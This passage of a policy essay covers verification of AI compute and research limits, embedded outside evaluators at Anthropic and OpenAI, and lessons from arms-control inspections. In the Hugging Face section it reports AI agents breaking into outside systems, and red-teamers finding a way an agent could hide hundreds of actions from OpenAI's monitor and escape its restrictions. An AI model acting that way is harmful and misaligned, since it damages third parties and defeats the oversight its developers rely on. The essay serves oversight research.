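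Inspectors can interview staff separately and look for inconsistencies. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question people who work at a plant. Lie detectors would help if they worked, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Intelligence agencies can collect financial records, intercepted messages and reports from informants without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing how they got it.

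### Combining six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues arrange these sources, along with the technical methods for checking declared runs, into six layers.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A log of the chip's own activity | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | A record of the data chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware |
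| Sensors outside the chip | An estimate of total computing, to compare with declared work | Needs new sensors and a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Answers that inspectors can compare | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without consent | Others cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once complete, to cover all four claims by itself. Governments could start on the last three layers now. Taps and sensors provide information about a chip only after someone attaches them, so the search for hidden data centres depends mostly on people, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales.

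Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of revealing a particular hidden project within a year. Suppose also that the layers are independent, meaning that when one misses the project, the others are no more likely to miss it. The chance that at least one finds it is then

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent". Whistleblowing, interviews and much of intelligence work all need an insider who is willing to talk, so without one they fail together. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, so that each layer has a 55% chance of finding them, and the other half are careful, so that each layer has a 5% chance. Each layer's average chance is still 30%, but the six layers together now find only 63% of the projects, and only 26% of the careful ones. By the compliance formula given earlier, a 26% chance of detection is barely enough to deter a developer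 that would lose three times what it hoped to gain, and it would not deter a government that expected a decisive advantage.

More layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest party in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11%. A verifier could wait until two layers agreed before accusing anyone, which would cut the chance of a false accusation to below 1%. But even if the layers were fully independent, this would cut the chance of finding a hidden project from 88% to 58%. It seems better to treat one alarm as grounds for an inspection and to require more evidence for a penalty.

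### Training spread over many sites

Much of the physical evidence is useful only if training a frontier model requires a very large building. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model over ordinary internet connections. The simulation suggests that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site too small to require registration. This would cost more than training in one place, and Rahman thinks companies have little reason to pay for it now but might if regulation became a serious obstacle.

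The exact results are uncertain, because the largest published experiment used about a hundredth of the compute Rahman expects to be feasible. The general conclusion is more certain, because researchers keep reducing how much data the sites must exchange.

Distributed training makes satellite images and power records less useful but records of purchases and people more useful, because it takes more chips in total and more staff to install and maintain them, each of whom might talk. Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private organisations and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programmes get a high rating against private organisations and a low one against states, while short-notice inspections are moderately effective against both. No single measure would stop a determined state. Rahman recommends using all three, together with ordinary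 intelligence work, and requiring owners to register clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

### Why limits on research are harder to check

Better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, so some proposals would restrict AI research as well as training runs. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the American reporting threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. A research limit is also harder to define than a compute limit, which needs only a number. Someone would have to judge whether an experiment counts as forbidden, and Scher leaves that question open.

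Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Most people and companies also obey the law, and Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

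The scarcity of experts will matter less as AI systems take over research. A secret project that needs only chips has far fewer people who could report it or answer an inspector's questions, which weakens at least two of the six layers. Copies of an AI system are also much harder to find than human researchers. But monitoring everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

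Scher lists 28 possible measures, from search warrants to restrictions on which models a chip may run. For companies that have declared themselves, Scher favours automated review of their code and of what their AI systems are working on, with people reviewing only suspicious cases. Inspectors could also check training runs on large, monitored clusters for undisclosed methods. A group that had secretly found a better algorithm would then risk discovery by using it on those clusters. It could still use the algorithm in an undiscovered data centre, so Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for limits on research too.

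## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Technical checks on training runs are not ready for frontier models, and developers have so far accepted a simpler form of oversight by human evaluators. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices, use company computers, read internal records and question staff. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. Critics doubt that OpenAI's assessors have enough access to qualify.

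The companies have accepted something between disclosure and verification. They do not need the evaluators' permission to train, since none of these evaluators can refuse, delay or stop a training run. How close the arrangement comes to verification depends on who picks the evidence. An evaluator who reads only what the company has selected mostly has to trust the company. An evaluator who can search the company's records and ask its engineers unexpected questions is hard to fool, because many people would have to tell the same false story.

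### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Other admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

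OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and one from another safety nonprofit. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

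Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Questioning a model cannot show whether the company's monitoring covers everything its agents do.

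METR had already tried testing models earlier, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 12 September Amodei went further and made placing evaluators inside the companies the first step of his plan for slowing down. Altman also promised outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

### What outsiders found in OpenAI's monitoring

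OpenAI uses a monitoring system to watch what AI agents do inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, tried to get around it. They found an exploit that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports.

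METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. This finding matters more for overseeing training, because a model in reinforcement learning often works with real software tools and can do harm long before anyone decides to release it.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its frontier models. OpenAI also told the two nonprofits that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The nonprofits had verified the vulnerabilities but not the fixes.

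The conditions were strict. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and their computers never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness next time.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. The six researchers have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions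 are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the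 top tier, which has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

The first big product of the arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

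Sinha objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the companies. METR estimated one from inside, but its estimate is too rough to enforce a limit. If a treaty capped progress at one and a half times the old rate, METR's estimate would be consistent with both compliance and a serious violation.

Readers can't check the figure either. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. Redactions limited to those categories might still have removed a good deal, since the facts that best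 show how fast a company is advancing are also the ones its rivals would most like to have.

### OpenAI's four pilots

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

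METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the work is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second review of the monitoring system depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it will cover.

Apollo has six researchers inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

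Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Apollo, the Hugging Face incident began at that internal stage.

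OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's analysis and will use it to find and fix faults during training. This is useful, but as Zvi remarks, it is more like a supplier's work than an auditor's.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access to training | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal records, including data on training compute | No access to model architecture |
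| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in one run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Only the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models undermine their developers' controls | Code, datasets, checkpoints and results of reinforcement learning | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from past training and evaluation runs | No published results on internal-only models |
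| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Analysis of runs while they are under way | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The limits on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

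These rules would worry an employee who had seen something wrong. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public, and getting no good answer.

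OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has secrets to protect, and a pilot is a reasonable way to start. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale warn the limits on access could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

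### Whether the access reaches compute

All five arrangements cover training in some way, but mostly to find out how models behave. The terms OpenAI has described for its four assessors do not include checking how much compute a run used, so OpenAI could meet them without disclosing the size of its next run.

METR is better placed at Anthropic, where it has reviewed internal data on training compute. Anthropic treats this data as commercially sensitive and won't publish it, but METR could confirm that a run had stayed below a limit without disclosing the figure. METR would still rely on Anthropic's own records, though it could check them against bills from the cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic, if it had the right to see those bills.

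The ban on architectural details might prevent METR from comparing the two standard estimates of training compute. One estimate requires the number of parameters, which a company could well argue is part of the architecture. METR would then have to rely on the other, which is based on chips and running time. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic does try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason, after an internal review.

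### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

Anthropic requires an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce also accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire is harder to call independent, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Zvi relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down.

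Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. An evaluator that lost access to both companies would have little left to evaluate, so it has a reason to criticize them tactfully.

METR's record suggests that it can resist this pressure. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate, noting that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it has given anyone else. This example involves only one company and one evaluator, and it would have been a harder test if METR had found a model too dangerous to keep training.

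The companies' wish to control publication is better documented. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out standard terms that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. In September 2026 Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control in private talks, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Within days, Anthropic had become more flexible.

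Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Both companies also fear that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival, and one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder to compare two developers. Rivals need that comparison if each will hold back only while the others do.

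### The White House Accord

Both companies also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which they pledged to the government that they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilots as part of keeping that pledge. But the Accord sets out what companies "should" do, with no penalties for those that don't.

American officials have a stricter standard for agreements about foreign investment. When a foreign purchase of an American company raises security concerns, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can let it go ahead on conditions, such as barring the new owner from sensitive data. The conditions have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

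By that standard, the pledge on evaluators is weak. It might be effective if every company hosted a team like METR's at Anthropic, but a company could arguably also satisfy it by giving evaluators six weeks with selected documents. Zvi thinks OpenAI's pilots plausibly meet the Accord even though they fall well short of what Altman promised.

Anyone can verify that a company has signed an agreement with an evaluator, but without a common standard for access, it is much harder to verify that the evaluator saw enough. The best evidence is what evaluators disclose about the limits of their work. METR, Apollo and Transluce all have the right to disclose these limits, but that right comes from their contracts with the companies.

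Monitoring has to last as long as the promise does. METR's team at Anthropic could do this, but Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

The Accord fails most clearly on enforcement. A foreign investor that breaks its conditions risks a fine, and the President can force it to sell the company, but a developer that expelled its evaluators would risk bad publicity and perhaps political trouble. The Accord may still be useful as a first draft of a law, because a company that has publicly endorsed outside evaluation will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring it.

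### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on site to spot trouble before it reaches the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

One difference from bank supervision is the size of the team. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive about the arrangement and hopes it becomes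 standard.

Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they may not need to. Random sampling works as well for documents as for segments of a training run, so a sample of a few hundred records would probably expose a problem that affected 1% of all records. This works only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from a complete set of records and recognise the problem when they see it. A larger team at OpenAI would not help much if OpenAI still chose the documents.

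Karpf makes a more basic objection to the comparison, arguing that bank examiners are effective because the state enforces their authority. An examiner can demand a bank's records by law, and a banker who deliberately misleads one can go to prison. The regulator can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice or remove the executives responsible. METR has none of these powers. Anthropic decides what METR may see, and if METR found a training run alarming, it could only warn the company and publish its findings, subject to redactions.

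National banks in the United States pay fees that fund their own regulator, but few people think the examiners work for the banks, because a bank can't pick its examiners or send them away. A developer could likewise pay for its evaluators if somebody else appointed them.

METR is stronger than a bank examiner in one respect, because it can publish its opinion of Anthropic, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Publicity is METR's main power. But no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host evaluators, so either company could presumably let an arrangement lapse after an unwelcome report. Amodei's later plan for legislation would legally require the companies to host them.

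## What arms control shows about inspection

Arms-control inspectors, like METR's team at Anthropic, depend on an invitation, because nobody can force a government to sign a treaty. Rival governments have still let inspectors into missile bases, nuclear reactors and privately owned chemical plants, usually after years of refusing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the nuclear agreements as a precedent for AI. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes fairly optimistically that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large training runs would be no worse than ones governments have already managed. How far that conclusion holds depends on which agreement is used as the model.

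| Agreement | What verifiers counted | Who checked | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Each government, from a distance | None |
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | Each government, mainly by satellite | None |
| INF (1987), START I (1991), New START (2010) | Missiles, bombers and warheads | American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors | 10 to 28 a year |
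| Nuclear safeguards (from the 1970s) | Uranium and plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency | Typically every one, three or twelve months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Stockpiles, and certain chemicals made by industry | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About 240 a year at industrial plants |

### The test ban that needed no inspectors

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that neither number came from a seismologist.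 Each visit was also an opportunity to spy.

They never settled the difference. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but not underground. Neither side had to admit an inspector or reveal anything about its weapons. Baker finds no clear violation since, though the evidence is mixed on whether the 1979 Vela incident was a test.

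Compliance was easy because the treaty required so little. The two countries went on to explode more than a thousand nuclear devices underground and kept improving their weapons. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can detect would have the same weakness, because developers could move the work to smaller data centres.

Better sensors eventually removed the technical objection to a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, but political disagreement remains. An international network of about 300 sensor stations now monitors shock waves from tests and samples the air for particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests, and verification costs about $100 million a year. But the ban that the network serves, which governments drew up in 1996, has still not entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

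### From satellites to the factory gate

The Soviet government rejected international inspection when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, and rejected it again in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) because it feared espionage. The 1972 agreements therefore relied on satellites and other remote methods. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Verifiers counted launchers, such as silos, because silos are large and do not move.

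Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, which carried three warheads each. That added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own missiles later in the decade. Neither country violated the agreement, because it limited launchers.

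The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced inspectors. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Banning the whole class made checking simpler, because finding even one missile afterwards would prove a violation. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk was harder to check, because it had assembled a banned missile and still assembled a permitted one that looked much like it. Thirty American monitors lived beside the plant, and a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Utah. The monitors watched the perimeter, measured anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, and X-rayed it if necessary. They never went inside, so the factory could keep its production methods secret.

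START I and New START extended inspections to long-range weapons, the ones each country relied on for its survival. Under New START, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. Quotas under the three treaties ranged from 10 to 28 inspections a year, all more than the seven that Khrushchev had refused.

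Baker finds only one government accusation of serious secret cheating under these three treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections under that treaty had ended on schedule in 2001, so American intelligence had to find the missile without them. US officials later said the programme had probably begun by the mid-2000s. Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate. That may be right for a missile programme that takes many years to build up, but detection that slow would be useless against a training run that lasts three months.

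These arrangements also lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. New START, the last treaty capping the two arsenals, expired in February 2026 (The Moderate Voice, *AI builders say slow down. The president says go faster*). Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### Nuclear safeguards, and what they missed in Iraq

Nuclear safeguards are closer to what a compute agreement would need, because they cover commercial plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare the declared amounts with what is on site, seal containers, and leave cameras running between visits.

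The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, before anyone could finish building a weapon. For plutonium, this quantity is 8 kilograms, although critics say a competent designer would need much less. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. An operator could take 8 kilograms by emptying four containers, or by removing 20 grams from each of 400.

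Inspectors need different checks for the two tricks. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four empty containers, they must look at about 440, but a quick weighing is enough. To detect the 20-gram thefts they need very precise measurements, but of only five containers, because the chance that at least one of the five is short is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The IAEA combines quick checks of many items with precise checks of a few, and aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

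This has worked for declared material. Baker knows of no country that has tried to divert a significant quantity from a safeguarded facility. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the agency's basic safeguards did not detect. Iraq came close to a bomb, and ran part of the programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned how far Iraq had got only after the Gulf War of 1991.

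The negotiators had knowingly left this gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought few countries could manage the whole production process alone, and considered wider access politically impossible. Wider access became politically possible after Iraq, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location and, once there, wipe surfaces for stray particles. Inspectors used this method to find traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran.

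The stronger system still has gaps. Countries can decline the protocol. Of the 132 countries that had both the protocol and basic safeguards in force in 2021, the agency had not finished deciding whether 60 had undeclared material. It also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Discovering a violation does not necessarily stop a country, either. The first inspections in North Korea revealed that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted, but it later left the treaty and built a bomb.

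Commercial rivalry nearly kept some countries out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what inspectors could disclose. The nuclear powers eased the fear of disadvantage by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, which the treaty did not require. An IAEA history from 1998 reports no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. A leading AI developer that wants its competitors inspected would probably have to let inspectors into its own data centres first.

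### Managed access in chemical plants

Chemical weapons are harder to separate from ordinary business than nuclear ones. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets companies make many of the same substances for peaceful purposes. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have.

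Companies tell their own government what they make, and the government passes these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If a plant produces more than 200 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical, such as phosgene, inspectors may visit for up to 24 hours with five days' notice. Plants that handle enough of the less common weapons ingredients in Schedule 2 get 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match its declaration and that it isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents.

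The convention also allows "challenge inspections". Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused country may not refuse. In 1984 the United States had proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it grew less keen as officials thought about its own secret sites. Britain practised on its own military bases and helped to develop a compromise called managed access. The convention's Verification Annex permits the host, among other things, to

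- remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain banned or restricted chemicals are present;
- ask inspectors to choose a share of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- admit only individual inspectors to the most sensitive areas, in exceptional cases.

A host that withholds access has to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way. For example, inspectors might accept a covered machine if a swab from the pipe beside it came back clean. Limiting a laboratory to reporting whether a chemical is present or absent is similar to Shavit's trusted cluster, which reports only whether a segment of training passed.

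The chemical industry helped write these rules. Companies had good reason to fear that inspectors would learn their formulas, but they also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after Iraq used it in the 1980s, made partly with ingredients bought from Western firms. Industry representatives advised the negotiators, and companies opened working plants for trial inspections, which showed them what a visit would expose before the rules became binding. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from around the world publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

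Chemical companies also had a financial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. It restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, as the Montreal Protocol does for substances that damage the ozone layer. When the US Senate debated ratifying the convention in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for it and warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Congress then let the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention does not allow such refusals. AI developers currently have no equivalent incentive, because no large market is closed to those who refuse inspection.

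No routine industrial inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. That could mean that the visits deter cheats or that cheats go elsewhere. Governments committed all the serious violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, someone used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. No government used a challenge inspection, the tool intended for such suspicions, in the convention's first 25 years.

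Managed access would need to be much faster for computing than for chemical weapons. In a challenge inspection, the host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a nerve agent might survive that long. In the same time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Its operator could also delete the logs before inspectors got in.

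### Chips compared with uranium

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are scarce and countable, and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. Baker calculates that inspections to account for chips in data centres could cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, less than Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX for four days of computing.

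The resemblance is weaker once inspectors are inside the data centre. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing its container, but a chip used for a forbidden training run stays in its rack and looks the same afterwards. Uranium also leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can find years later, while a computation leaves no trace unless something records it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to check an AI agreement, five of which need no consent from the suspected country. They think inspectors in a data centre could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their own activity.

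A "significant quantity" of uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, stays about the same from year to year because it depends on physics. The equivalent number of chips changes with the state of the art. About 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, then two years later about 1,000 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Inspectors would then have to look for undeclared sites the size of a room rather than a warehouse.

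War on the Rocks places computing between missiles, which sit in recognisable silos, and biology, where the same tank can brew beer, vaccines or weapons. A single cluster may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers. A monitor checking one training run might also learn how the chips connect, how often they fail, and how quickly a country could mobilise them for something else. The article proposes "filterability", a system that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party confirm what the monitors collected. Managed access does this with covers and swabs. It is still conjecture whether anything could do it for a frontier cluster against another country's intelligence service.

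AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because rivals with better software can infer more from the same records. Harmless-looking compliance reports, combined with data on power use and hiring, might reveal when a laboratory will finish its next model. A developer therefore has to consider what a rival could infer from today's reports using software available in five years. This was much less of a concern when weapons inspectors relied mainly on tape measures.

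*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a broader objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. This is a good reason not to rely on inspectors to enforce a treaty that bans "unsafe" models. It matters less for a limit on compute, which is a physical quantity, provided the monitors can trust the records.

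Baker advises starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and could search properly for secret ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Changes it could adopt by majority vote came years sooner than those that each country had to ratify, so an AI agreement should probably let its inspectors adopt new tools without a new treaty. But arms control took 15 years to move from satellite monitoring to missile inspections, and nuclear safeguards took about three decades to reach undeclared sites. If AI systems are already speeding up AI research, governments may not have that long.

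### SALT as a model for a speed limit

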